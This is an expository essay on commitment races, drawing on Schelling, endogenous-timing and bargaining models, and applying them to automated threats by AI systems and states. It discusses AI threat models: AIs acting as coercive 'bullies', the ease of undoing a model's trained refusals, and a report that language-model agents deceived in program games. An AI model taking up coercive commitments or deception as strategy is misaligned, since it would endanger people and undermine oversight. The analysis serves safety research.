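# Commitment races: early threats compared with early restraint

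## Threats, restraint and the argument that only threats start a race

In a commitment race, each side hurries to commit itself before the other, sooner than would be best for both. The idea grew out of game theory and nuclear strategy. People who work on AI safety adopted it because a machine might hold its owner to a course of action more firmly than any human official could.

Suppose one state holds a strait that another claims. The claimant orders a missile-control system to strike unless the strait is ceded by the first of the month, and gives up the means of cancelling the order. Now suppose a state orders the same kind of system never to strike first, again with no way to cancel the order. Both orders take a decision about war out of human hands. According to a common argument, only the ultimatum is worth issuing before the rival issues an order of its own, so governments would rush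 to issue ultimatums but not to renounce a first strike.

### What counts as a commitment

A commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options, so that others can count on what one will do. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) gives the example of a house sale in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows that he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would now rather lose the house than pay more than $16,000, so the seller can either accept that price or keep the house.

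The bet works by penalizing anyone who breaks their word. An army that burns the bridge behind it goes further by removing the option of retreat. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, Patell and Guest (2026) make the same distinction between "tying hands", which increases the penalty for breaking one's word, and "foreclosure guarantees", which make breaking it difficult or impossible.

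The house example also illustrates the payoffs in a race. Suppose the seller would accept any price from $16,000 up. The surplus, meaning what the parties gain together by agreeing instead of fighting or walking away, is then $4,000. If the buyer commits first to $16,000, he gets the whole surplus. If the seller commits first to $19,000, the buyer gets $1,000 and the seller gets $3,000. A party's leader payoff is what it gets if it commits first, and its follower payoff is what it gets if it responds to the other's commitment. The buyer's leader payoff is therefore $4,000 and his follower payoff is $1,000. The seller's are $3,000 and $0.

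Schelling then has the two bargain by letter, in a society where a signed offer is absolutely binding. If their letters cross in the post, one fixing the price at $16,000 and the other at $19,000, there is no sale. These commitments are incompatible, meaning that the parties cannot honour both without conflict, because together they claim $7,000 of a $4,000 surplus.

A commitment is credible when the other side believes that its maker will carry it out. Game theorists often also require that carrying it out would be rational when the moment comes, but Patell and Guest note that people may believe a commitment that fails this test. A commitment can also bind its maker without being believed. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, cites the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would retaliate without fail but which the Soviets had not told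 the Americans about. A good bluff is believed but does not bind its maker. Some devices also bind less than they seem to. In Schelling's example of a buyer who commits himself through a bet with a third party, the seller could find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer.

### Threats, promises and restraint

Schelling uses "threat" to mean a commitment to respond to the other side's action in a way that one would, by then, prefer not to. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, because you would rather not shoot if he ignored you. Telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway.

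A coercive threat, such as the ultimatum over the strait, is a commitment to harm another party unless it gives up something it has or could expect to get. A deterrent threat is a commitment to harm another party only if it attacks or takes something from the threatener. For example, the state holding the strait might announce that it will sink any fleet that tries to seize the strait.

A deterrent threat can stand for decades without a time limit, as Slantchev explains, but a demand needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can stall. Deterrent threats are weak against "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to trigger the response. Schelling advises attaching a threat to visible acts and leaving as little room as possible for judgment, even if the line has to be arbitrary. A programmer would similarly need a date, a threshold, and something a sensor can detect.

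Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. His example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. Both want the prisoner to be able to bind himself to silence, but neither can find a way to do it.

A restraint commitment, such as the order "never strike first", is a promise not to use an option that would harm the other side. Patell and Guest use "restraint" more narrowly, for a decision not to threaten a rival state's survival even with AI that would make it easy. Conditional restraint holds only while the other side meets a stated condition, as in "we will not strike first so long as your missiles stay unfuelled". This can sound like a deterrent threat, but if the condition fails, conditional restraint only leaves the state free to strike, whereas a deterrent threat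 commits it to striking.

Real strategies mix threats and restraint. An ultimatum has no force if the strike will come anyway, so a state that says "cede or we strike" must also promise not to strike if the other side cedes. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that deterrence requires a state both to threaten aggressors with punishment and to promise better treatment to those who abstain, so it needs a reputation for restraint as well as for resolve.

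### When each one costs something

Schelling observes that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, while a promise is a burden when it succeeds. The claimant to the strait fires nothing if the holder gives way, but has a war it did not want if the holder refuses. If it instead promises aid in return for disarmament, it has to provide that aid when the rival disarms.

It follows that too large a promise wastes the excess, while too large a threat is often just superfluous. Someone who needs only tear gas but has only a grenade can threaten with the grenade, and if the threat works the difference costs nothing. This changes once the threat might fail, and Schelling works out by how much. In terms of the strait, let the claimant get 1 if the holder cedes, 0 if the holder refuses and no strike follows, and −Y if a strike follows. Let the holder get 0 by ceding, 1 by refusing if no strike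 follows, and −X if one does. The claimant commits itself to strike with probability π after a refusal. The holder does better to cede when

π > 1/(1 + X).

Now add a probability P that the threat fails regardless, perhaps because the message went astray or the claimant misread the holder. The claimant's expected payoff is

(1 − P) − PπY,

which falls as π rises. So the claimant wants the smallest π that still frightens the holder. With X = 4, Y = 9 and P = 0.1, a threat of certain attack is worth exactly 0, no better than making no threat at all. A threat carrying just over a 20% chance of attack is worth about 0.72. The whole difference comes from the one case in ten where the threat doesn't work.

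### What could bind a machine

An automated commitment is carried out by a machine that its owner cannot easily stop or change. It is a separate question whether anyone can build one that a rival would believe. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, classifies possible commitment mechanisms for a world with several powerful AI systems and finds serious drawbacks in all of them.

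The simplest device is a fixed automatic response that outsiders can understand. Leskelä's example is the Soviet system thought to have been able to launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor input alone. Automatic import duties are a milder version. Slantchev notes that many countries impose them when another country subsidises its exports. Simple devices cope badly with events their designers did not foresee, and Leskelä mentions near-launches that began with odd weather. A simple device also leaves in place the clever agent who installed it, and that agent may have arranged the surroundings to leave a way out.

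Delegation is more flexible. Schelling describes a bargaining agent whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side, and an insurance company that will sue where a private driver would settle, because it has a reputation to maintain. An AI agent could fill either role. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) treats restrictions built into an AI as commitment devices for its user. A firm that discloses which system its agents run on can make its cooperation credible without others having to know its motives. This assumes that counterparties can identify the system. Leskelä argues that the rival must first believe that the decision has been handed over. The rival learns little from the handover if the delegate is as complex and opaque as its principal.

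Early writers on AI safety favoured mutual inspection. In what game theorists call program equilibrium, each party submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting, so a party can write one that cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return. Leskelä doubts that this suits systems produced by large-scale training, whose workings may be as opaque as a brain's. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that inspection can also fail if a party cannot read all the code or if the owner changes it afterwards. Even readable code does not guarantee good conduct. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that language-model agents in such games have both cooperated and deceived.

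The problem is even harder for states. According to Patell and Guest, a government that claims its AI will never help to attack a rival must convince the rival that this is true of every advanced system the rival knows of, and that no secret ones exist. Because anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can easily undo its trained refusals, the government may also have to show that nobody has altered the model since its inspection.

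Leskelä's remaining mechanisms rely on other parties:

- **A central arbitrator.** Several AI systems could jointly build a much larger one to judge whether each of them means what it says. Running it might cost more than the extra trade is worth.
- **Networks of trust.** If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of a common history, then A and C can deal through B. How far such chains reach depends on who happens to resemble or know whom.
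- **Repeated dealings and punishment.** An agent that expects to meet the same partners again has a reason to keep its word. But an agent planning for the very long term may stay honest while the stakes are low and defect once they are high enough.

Threats and cooperative agreements may use different mechanisms. Several mechanisms need the other side's help, which a trading partner has reason to give. Leskelä remarks that the target of a threat has little reason to go through a costly procedure for proving that the threat is real. The exception is the crude automatic device, which anyone can understand without cooperating. It suits a destructive threat well but may be too crude for a complicated contract.

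### The race and the five premises

Schelling described the core of the idea in 1960, writing that in a world where anyone can make an absolute commitment at will, the object is to be first with a firm offer. The term "commitment race" comes from Kokotajlo's 2019 online post *The "Commitment Races" problem*, which first dated the discussion among AI researchers to 2016 and later corrected this to 2009.

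*The Commitment Races problem* uses "consequentialists" in a special sense, for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. They therefore give in to a credible threat however unfairly it arose. Such agents want to commit early, before they have learned much about one another. An agent counts as committing first if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, even if the other committed at an earlier time. Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI could make drastic commitments more easily than people can, because an AI could "just alter the code". But this also makes the commitments less credible, since an owner who can rewrite code to make a commitment can usually rewrite it to drop one.

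The argument that only threats start a race sets this worry beside the case of restraint. It has five premises:

1. A party that commits first to a coercive threat wins a larger share of the surplus than it would get by responding to its rival's threat.
2. Both sides therefore hurry to commit, sooner than would be best for the two of them.
3. A party that commits first to restraint wins nothing from its rival by being first.
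4. So nobody hurries to commit to restraint.
5. The hurry is what makes automated commitment dangerous.

Premises 1 and 2 put Kokotajlo's reasoning in terms of shares, and premises 3 and 4 add the contrast with restraint. Premise 5 is stronger than anything in the post, where Kokotajlo says that commitments made too soon can end in disaster but is unsure how big the problem is. It also bears most directly on policy. If it holds along with the other four, a government worried about machines and war should concentrate on automated ultimatums and need not worry about how soon pledges like "never strike first" are made.

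## A test for when both sides want to commit first

A commitment can start a race only if the party that leads does better than the party that follows. Write L for a party's leader payoff and F for its follower payoff. Both sides have a reason to hurry when

L₁ > F₁ and L₂ > F₂.

Each side must do better by committing first than by committing second. Schelling's house sale passes this test because the buyer and the seller would each get more by committing first. If only one side wants to commit first, it doesn't need to hurry, because the other side isn't competing with it.

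The other side must also see the commitment before making its own choice, and the commitment must be hard to undo.

The power to commit is safe enough when only one party has it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir about two-player games in which one player, the leader, can commit first to a random choice with fixed odds. The leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game played simultaneously. (An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.) If both players can commit, each has to worry that the other will do so first.

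### Three small games

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If one swerves and the other doesn't, the one who swerves gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel leaves the other a choice between 1 and 0, so the other swerves. Whichever driver commits first gets 4, and the other gets 1.

If both drivers have a lock, each can use it at once or wait to see what the other does. Without locks, each driver goes straight half the time in the symmetric equilibrium and expects a payoff of 2. Each would like to have the only lock, but when both have one, there is an equilibrium in which each locks the wheel with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of only 4/3. In that equilibrium, both lock and crash in four cases out of nine.

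The Prisoner's Dilemma works differently. Suppose two states each decide whether to keep their missiles unfuelled (cooperate) or fuel them (defect). They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If one state commits unconditionally to cooperating, its rival gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so it defects and the committed state gets 0. A state that could choose any unconditional commitment would therefore commit to defecting, which gives both sides 1.

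If one side commits to "I cooperate if you do", the rival gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by not cooperating. The rival therefore cooperates and both get 3, whichever side made the offer. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) calls this a "reverse Stackelberg" commitment, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that lead and firms that follow. The leader commits to a rule that sets a reply to each action the follower might take. With a less generous rule, the leader could claim more than half the gain, which would make leading attractive again.

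In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who hunts hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. When they choose at the same time, a hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other will do so is above 3/4. If one hunter commits to the stag first, the other knows they will get 4 by joining and 3 by hunting hares, so they join and both get 4.

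| Game | First commitment | Leader gets | Follower gets | Do both want to lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Drive straight on | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate regardless | 0 | 5 | No, each would rather follow |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate if the other does | 3 | 3 | No, the order is irrelevant |
| Stag Hunt | Hunt the stag | 4 | 4 | No, the order is irrelevant |

Committing early can still lead to a worse outcome in a game like the Stag Hunt. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, analyse a game in which two players get 2 each by coordinating on one option, 1 each by coordinating on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. Either player could bring about the better outcome by committing first. But if both can commit early, there is also an equilibrium in which both commit early to the worse option, because each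 expects the other to do so and fears a mismatch if it waits. Van Damme and Hurkens needed quite restrictive definitions of a sensible equilibrium to rule this out.

Sometimes both parties have an interest in a particular order. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) considers a party with information and a party that acts on it, each able to promise payments. An efficient equilibrium always exists if the party that acts commits first, but not necessarily under the other orders. Even when that party commits first, some bad equilibria remain.

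### Choosing when to move

In most textbook games the theorist decides who moves first. In 1990 the economists Hamilton and Slutsky proposed two games in which the players decide. Much of the later work on "endogenous timing" builds on these two games, and most of that work concerns pairs of competing firms.

*Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) describes a market in which two firms produce at no cost and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the firms choose output simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one leads, it makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 and earns 9. If both make 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything, an outcome van Damme and Hurkens call a "Stackelberg war".

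In Hamilton and Slutsky's *observable delay* game, each firm first announces whether it will choose its output early or late, and must stick to that timing. Moving early earns a firm 18 instead of 16 if its rival moves late, and 16 instead of 9 if its rival moves early. Both firms therefore move early and neither leads. The race doesn't lower their profits, because each would also have earned 16 if both had moved late.

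The *action commitment* game is closer to a commitment race. A firm that wants to move early must fix its output immediately, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. Committing to 6 units earns 18 if the rival waits and nothing if the rival also commits to 6. In equilibrium, either firm can lead, or both can commit early to 4 units. As van Damme and Hurkens point out, Schelling had already seen that a party might hold back from committing for fear that the other would commit too.

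*Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game* (Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa, 2009) shows what happens when a firm must pay a charge to lead. Neither firm leads if the charge exceeds the extra profit from leading rather than moving simultaneously, which is 2 in the example above. With a smaller charge, there is an equilibrium in which each firm commits early with some probability. As the charge shrinks towards zero, that probability rises towards 1, but the output each firm commits to falls from 6 units towards 4, because a firm claims less when it expects its rival to commit as well. So parties may rush to commit without making extreme demands, at least where they can choose how much to claim. *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) reports laboratory tests of the observable delay game in which many people chose the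 later period anyway.

Uncertainty is another reason to wait, because a firm that commits early can't act on what it learns later. In work that van Damme and Hurkens summarise, two firms both move early when they know what demand will be, and both move late when they are very unsure.

When the parties are unequal, the one that would fare better if both committed tends to lead. Suppose one firm in the example has a production cost of 2 per unit. It now earns 8 by leading and about 7.1 when both firms choose simultaneously, a gain of 0.9. Its lower-cost rival gains about 2.7 by leading. If both commit to their leading outputs, the higher-cost firm loses 4 while the lower-cost firm still earns 7. Van Damme and Hurkens argue that the lower-cost firm will therefore lead, because committing is less risky for it. Amir and Stepanova, in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*,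 reach a similar result for firms that compete on price. A firm with a large enough cost advantage does better by leading than by following, and in the simplest version of their model the low-cost firm always leads.

Price competition usually favours the follower, though. A firm that leads with a high price encourages its rival to raise prices too, but the rival can undercut it slightly. Both firms may then prefer having a leader to setting prices at the same time, but each hopes the other will lead. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, find that a leader generally emerges when the two sides' actions affect each other in the same direction and each side does more when the other does more.

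Their conditions also fit military spending by enemy countries. Each country's spending hurts the other, and each spends more when the other does. A country that leads spends less than it would if both chose at once, because it knows that its rival will cut back in response. Restraint can therefore benefit the leader even when it is unconditional. But if the rivals are evenly matched, each would rather the other cut first, so they don't race to show restraint. Von Stengel proved in 2010 that in a symmetric game between two firms, the follower gets either more than the leader or less than it would if both chose at once. The follower in the spending game does better than if both chose at once, so it also does better than the leader.

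A party may also hurry only to avoid following. McAdams, in *Endogenous Timing of Moves in 2x2 Games*, gives an example with two American funding agencies, the Department of Energy and the defence research agency DARPA. Each must fund either battery or solar research, and each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If the Department leads, it chooses solar and DARPA follows, for payoffs of 3 to the Department and 2 to DARPA. If DARPA leads, both fund batteries, for payoffs of 2 to the Department and 4 to DARPA. Both agencies do better by leading than by following, so the example passes the test. But both also fund batteries if they move simultaneously. DARPA can therefore get its best outcome by requesting its money now, which stops the Department from leading. If the Department also requests its money now, no collision follows.

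McAdams proves that every two-by-two game with exactly one equilibrium has a single predictable outcome when players first commit to moving early or late. This covers the Prisoner's Dilemma but not Chicken or the Stag Hunt, which each have several equilibria. The result also applies to games in which both players want to move last, such as when a smuggler and a patrol boat each choose one of two channels and whichever commits first reveals its choice to the other.

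### Rushing and waiting

Economists call a rush to be first a pre-emption game, and a contest to hold out longest a war of attrition. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) defines both by how a player's reward changes as more players act before it. The reward falls in a pre-emption game and rises in a war of attrition.

Park and Smith's example of a pre-emption game is "Grab-the-Dollar". Money lies on a table, and the pot grows by one unit each period until someone takes it. Everyone would prefer a larger pot, but nobody wants someone else to take it first, so someone grabs it early and the players lose the later growth. For a war of attrition, they cite the biologist John Maynard Smith's model of two animals fighting over fallen prey. The first to give up loses, and fighting harms both. In the equilibrium that Park and Smith study, the losses from waiting use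 up the whole difference between the best and worst rewards.

*Rushes in Large Timing Games* (Anderson, Smith and Park, 2017) likewise finds that, in timing games with very many players, fear of pre-emption makes people act too early, while the hope of outlasting others makes them act too late. A promise of unconditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma belongs with the wars of attrition, because the state that promises first gets 0 and the other gets 5, so each waits for the other to promise.

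The same dispute can become either kind of game, depending on which choices the parties can make irreversible. If drivers can lock their steering, each hurries to do so first. Without locks, each keeps going, hoping the other will swerve, and the first to give way gets 1 while the other gets 4. New commitment technology could therefore turn a game of waiting for the other side to give way into a race to commit first.

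### Seeing a commitment and undoing it

Even a small chance that the follower will misread the commitment can remove the advantage of leading. Suppose one of the firms with no production costs plans to lead with 6 units, and its rival receives a report of that output that is occasionally wrong. If the rival is sure of the plan, it will treat any other figure as an error and make 3 units regardless. But then the leader would earn more by making 4.5 units, 20.25 instead of 18, and the rival can foresee this. The only pair of outputs that neither firm would want to change is 4 units each, the same as if neither had led.

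Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in observing the first move removes the advantage of moving first. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if players never randomise. If they can randomise, games like Bagwell's always have an equilibrium close to the leader's outcome when the noise is small. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players, so slight noise probably matters less in practice than his theorem suggests.

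In Chicken, noise causes a different problem because moving first no longer determines which driver swerves. The outcome in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves survives the noise, since it is already an equilibrium when the drivers choose simultaneously. The same outcome with the roles reversed survives for the same reason.

The follower may also not bother to look at the commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if looking takes the follower even a little effort or money, the payoffs are the same as if the commitment were hidden. This could weaken an ultimatum from a machine that takes effort to inspect, especially since, as Leskelä observed, the target has little reason to help prove that the threat is real.

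In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav let both sides change their announced plans as often as they like, at a cost that rises as a deadline approaches. In their example, a firm that already serves a market earns 12 if no rival enters, or 10 if it has prepared to fight one. If a rival enters, the incumbent earns 5 by leaving it alone and 2 by fighting. The rival gains 3 if left alone and loses 10 if fought. Switching plans at time *t* costs *t*.

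Until time 5, the incumbent would pay to switch to fighting if the rival were planning to enter, because the rival would then withdraw and the incumbent would get 10 instead of 5. The rival would still pay to withdraw until time 10. The rival anticipates this, so it stays out from the start, and the incumbent gets 12 without preparing to fight. If each firm instead made one irrevocable choice, an incumbent moving first would have to commit to fighting and would get only 10, while a rival moving first would enter and gain 3.

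Caruana and Einav prove that, apart from rare ties, games of this kind with two players and two actions have only one equilibrium, whatever the order of moves. The outcome depends on when each side would lose too much by changing course. A government that announces an automated ultimatum in January but can reprogram the system with little loss until June gains little by announcing first.

### Games that commitments leave unchanged

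On some blockchains, anyone can publish a smart contract, a program that runs automatically and that its creator can no longer control. Its code is usually public, so it can meet both practical conditions at once. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) ask which games would have the same outcome if players could bind themselves in this way, with "absolute" commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on what other players commit to. Their example is the sealed orders that British prime ministers write for submarine commanders in case a nuclear strike destroys the government. An enemy who could read them might commit to attacking if the orders call for retaliation. A prime minister who could commit first might instead declare that Britain will attack unless its enemies order their own submarines not to retaliate.

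The simplest case has two players. The holder has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The threatener can then trigger nuclear annihilation, which is infinitely bad for both. Without commitments, the threat is empty, so the holder keeps the coin and gets a payoff of 1, while the threatener gets 0. If the threatener can first commit to automatic annihilation unless it gets the coin, the holder gives it up and the payoffs are reversed.

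The holder could defend itself by committing first to keep the coin whatever happens. Each player then gets 1 by leading and 0 by following, so the coin game passes the test for a race. But the holder would be racing only to keep what it would have had if nobody could commit.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg k-resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when any *k* players can make absolute commitments, one after another in any order, before the game begins. A game is fully resilient if this holds when all the players can commit. The coin game isn't even 1-resilient, since giving the threatener alone the power to commit changes the outcome.

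A fully resilient game with a single equilibrium can't produce a commitment race, because each player's payoff is the same whatever order they commit in. Some games that aren't fully resilient don't produce one either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing to "I cooperate if you do" raises both payoffs from 1 to 3, so the game isn't fully resilient, but neither state minds which of them makes the commitment.

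A game's outcome can also stay the same when any one player can commit but change when two can. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, Ann must pass a decision to Bob, who would choose plan 3 or plan 4, or to Carol, who would choose plan 1 or plan 2. From best to worst, Ann ranks the plans 4, 3, 1, 2. Bob ranks them 3, 1, 4, 2, and Carol ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4. Without commitments, Ann goes to Bob, who chooses plan 3, and no player could do better by being the only one able to commit. But if Ann commits first and Bob second, she can commit to going to Carol unless Bob commits to plan 4. Carol would choose plan 2, which Bob likes least, so he commits to plan 4.

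Carol could rescue Bob by committing beforehand to plan 1, which he prefers to plan 4. If she commits last, she can't help him, because she would then actually have to carry out plan 1 when she would rather have plan 2. Landis and Schwartzbach use this reasoning to prove that a game resilient with *k* committing players is also resilient with fewer. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) had left that question open. A designer who shows that a system is safe when everyone can commit has therefore also shown that it is safe when fewer players can, whereas showing that it is safe against one committing player proves much less.

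They also compared two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until delivery. Earlier work had shown that honest trading was an equilibrium in both. But in one, a seller who commits first can refuse to send the goods unless the buyer commits to falsely disputing the delivery, which costs the buyer a deposit. The seller gains nothing from this, so only a malicious one would do it. The other contract, which sends disputes to an outside judge who is right more often than not, is fully resilient.

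When there are two players and each can see every earlier move, an efficient algorithm can check resilience by working backwards from the possible endings to find every outcome that a leader could force. With three players and some hidden moves, even 1-resilience is NP-hard to check, so a fast method that always worked would prove that P = NP. The proof turns a logic circuit into a game in which one player gains from committing exactly when some set of inputs makes the circuit output "true". With no limit on the number of players, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. It might therefore be possible to check a standoff between two states with no secrets completely, but perhaps not one among many states or AI systems.

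## Why committing first to a demand can pay, and what the hurry costs

Premise 1 is that a party gains by committing to a coercive demand before its rival does, and premise 2 is that both sides therefore commit too soon. These claims are most plausible where commitments are visible, final and easy to make. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines such a society, where nobody can ever go back on an offer after adding the words "cross my heart".

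In his house sale, nothing settles the price until someone commits. If one party insists on any price between $16,000 and $20,000, the other knows that the first would accept a worse one rather than lose the sale. A firm offer settles the price because only the other party can then prevent a breakdown, and only by accepting.

If only some people can bind themselves like this, they have an advantage over everyone else. A seller without the power to commit may demand $19,000, but the buyer knows the seller is only bargaining. In practice the power is a matter of degree. Schelling describes union leaders who persuade their members that the company could easily pay a wage of $2, so that the leaders would lose their own positions if they came back with $1.60. The US government can similarly bind itself by negotiating under a law that Congress won't reconvene in time to change. Often both sides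 have such a device, though Schelling notes that a democracy and a dictatorship won't be equally able to tie themselves to public opinion.

### Committing without knowing whether the other side has

The first firm offer wins only if it reaches the other side before they commit to their own. When Schelling's buyer and seller bargain by letter, each has to guess before signing an offer whether the other has already signed one or will sign one before the letter arrives.

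Suppose a buyer who doesn't sign ends up paying the seller's $19,000, which leaves him $1,000 better off than no sale. If he signs at $16,000, he gains $4,000 unless the seller also signs, in which case he gains nothing. Signing is better for him unless he thinks the chance that the seller also signs is above 75%. The seller has even less reason to wait, because he would then sell at $16,000, which is worth no more to him than keeping the house. He therefore loses nothing by risking a stalemate.

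Schelling adds that it can help to be unreachable. Someone who can't receive letters can't learn of a commitment by the other party that would have made him drop his own. If the other party knows this, they know the sale will fail unless they show restraint.

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford turned some of Schelling's reasoning into a formal model. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, presents a simple version. Two parties announce their demands at the same time. If the demands together fit within the surplus, each party gets what it asked for and they share anything left over. If they don't fit, each party learns its own cost of backing down, but not the other's, and then either insists on its demand or accepts what the other has offered. The cost of backing down is either zero or more than the whole surplus. Each party independently faces the high cost with probability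 q, in which case it won't back down and its attempt to commit has succeeded.

Dutta illustrates this kind of uncertainty with a 2011 dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Both took public positions before anyone knew which side the public would support. The public sided with Hazare, who would have lost credibility with a very large following if he had retreated, and the government backed down.

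A party can benefit from making a demand that the other side might be unable to accept. Suppose the surplus is 100, both sides plan to demand 50, and one considers demanding 100 instead. Each side's attempt to commit succeeds independently with probability q. If only the side demanding 100 succeeds, it gets 100. If both succeed, it gets nothing. Otherwise it can back down and still get 50, assuming that two parties who can both back down split the surplus evenly. Compared with demanding 50, it gains 50 with probability q(1 − q) and loses 50 with probability q², so the larger demand is better on average whenever q is below 1/2.

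Dutta finds the same threshold. When q is below 1/2, every equilibrium of the model carries some risk of disagreement. When q is higher, an even split can hold in the example above. But for any q, Dutta also finds an equilibrium in which the two sides make incompatible demands and fail to agree with probability q².

### Why a small cost makes conflict more likely

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) find that when each attempt to commit has a small cost, that cost discourages modest commitments but leaves extreme ones worthwhile. Pei (2025) explains the reasoning in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*.

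Suppose two sides who stay flexible split the 100 evenly, and that a commitment costs 1. Neither should commit to 50 or less, because staying flexible gets at least as much and costs nothing. Each side therefore knows its rival will either stay flexible or commit to more than 50.

A commitment to 70 yields 69 if the rival is flexible and −1 if the rival has committed. Committing to 100 with probability 0.7, and otherwise staying flexible, does better in both cases. This gamble yields 84.3 on average against a flexible rival and loses at most 0.7 on average against a committed one. A similar gamble beats every other demand between 50 and 100, so the only sensible choices are to demand everything or to stay flexible.

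If commitments never fail, three outcomes survive this process of elimination:

- One side takes the whole surplus and the other stays flexible.
- The same thing happens with the roles reversed.
- Both sides choose at random, and conflict is very likely.

When a commitment costs 1, each side in the random outcome demands everything 98% of the time. They fight in 96% of cases, and each expects to get only 1 of the 100 available. As the cost falls towards zero, each side's expected payoff falls with it and conflict becomes almost certain. In an earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship in which one party has authority over the other.

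When an attempt to commit binds with a probability q below 1, the only remaining outcome is that both sides try to claim everything. They fight if both attempts bind, which happens with probability q².

If q is 0.9, both attempts bind in 81% of cases and both sides get nothing. Each side has a 9% chance that only its own attempt binds, which gives it all 100. In the remaining 1% of cases neither attempt binds and they split the surplus evenly. Each side can therefore expect

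0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 50 = 9.5,

before the cost of the attempt. An even split would have given each of them 50.

Neither side can do better by holding back alone. If one side stays flexible while its rival tries to claim everything, it gets 50 in the 10% of cases where the rival's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. If it also tries to claim everything, it averages 95 in those cases instead of 50, which raises its overall average to 9.5. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) describe such demands as essentially a bet that everyone else's commitments will fail.

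This also explains why slight unreliability in commitments makes such a difference. A side whose rival's commitment is certain to bind can only lose by making a counter-commitment, so it may be content to yield. But if the rival's commitment might fail, a counter-commitment can win the whole surplus.

| Chance that an attempt binds (q) | Chance of conflict (q²) | Each side's expected payoff before costs | Both sides attempt if the cost is below |
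|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

More reliable commitments make both sides poorer, yet each side has a reason to make its own more reliable. Suppose both start with q = 0.5, so each expects 37.5. If one installs a machine that raises its own q to 0.9, it expects 47.5 and its rival expects 7.5. The rival then does slightly better by installing a similar machine, which leaves both expecting 9.5. So two governments could compete to make their threats harder to cancel even if neither cared who committed first.

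Conflict can also become more likely when more parties have to agree. Miettinen and Vanberg study committees in which each member can try to commit to a minimum share before a vote. If the committee needs unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes the most aggressive demand possible. Moderate demands are hard to sustain because a member can ask for more in the hope of getting the share freed when someone else's commitment fails. An equilibrium without delay requires more reliable commitments as the number of members grows.

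An 81% chance of conflict is nevertheless closer to a worst case than a forecast. Dutta traces the result to the assumption that q stays the same however much a party demands, and Pei finds that fair demands can prevail when each bargain becomes the starting point for the next. The models also don't explain why anyone would commit early, because both sides make their attempts at the same time. The 81% therefore measures the danger of committing without knowing what the other side is doing.

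### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that "consequentialists" are both "cowards", who usually give in to credible threats, and "bullies", who threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. Whichever of them commits first can therefore control much of what the others do.

The harm of being known for giving in can outweigh the benefit of doing so. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over his lunch money if that will attract more bullies. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or the effects on reputation too small, for this incentive to refuse to protect anyone.

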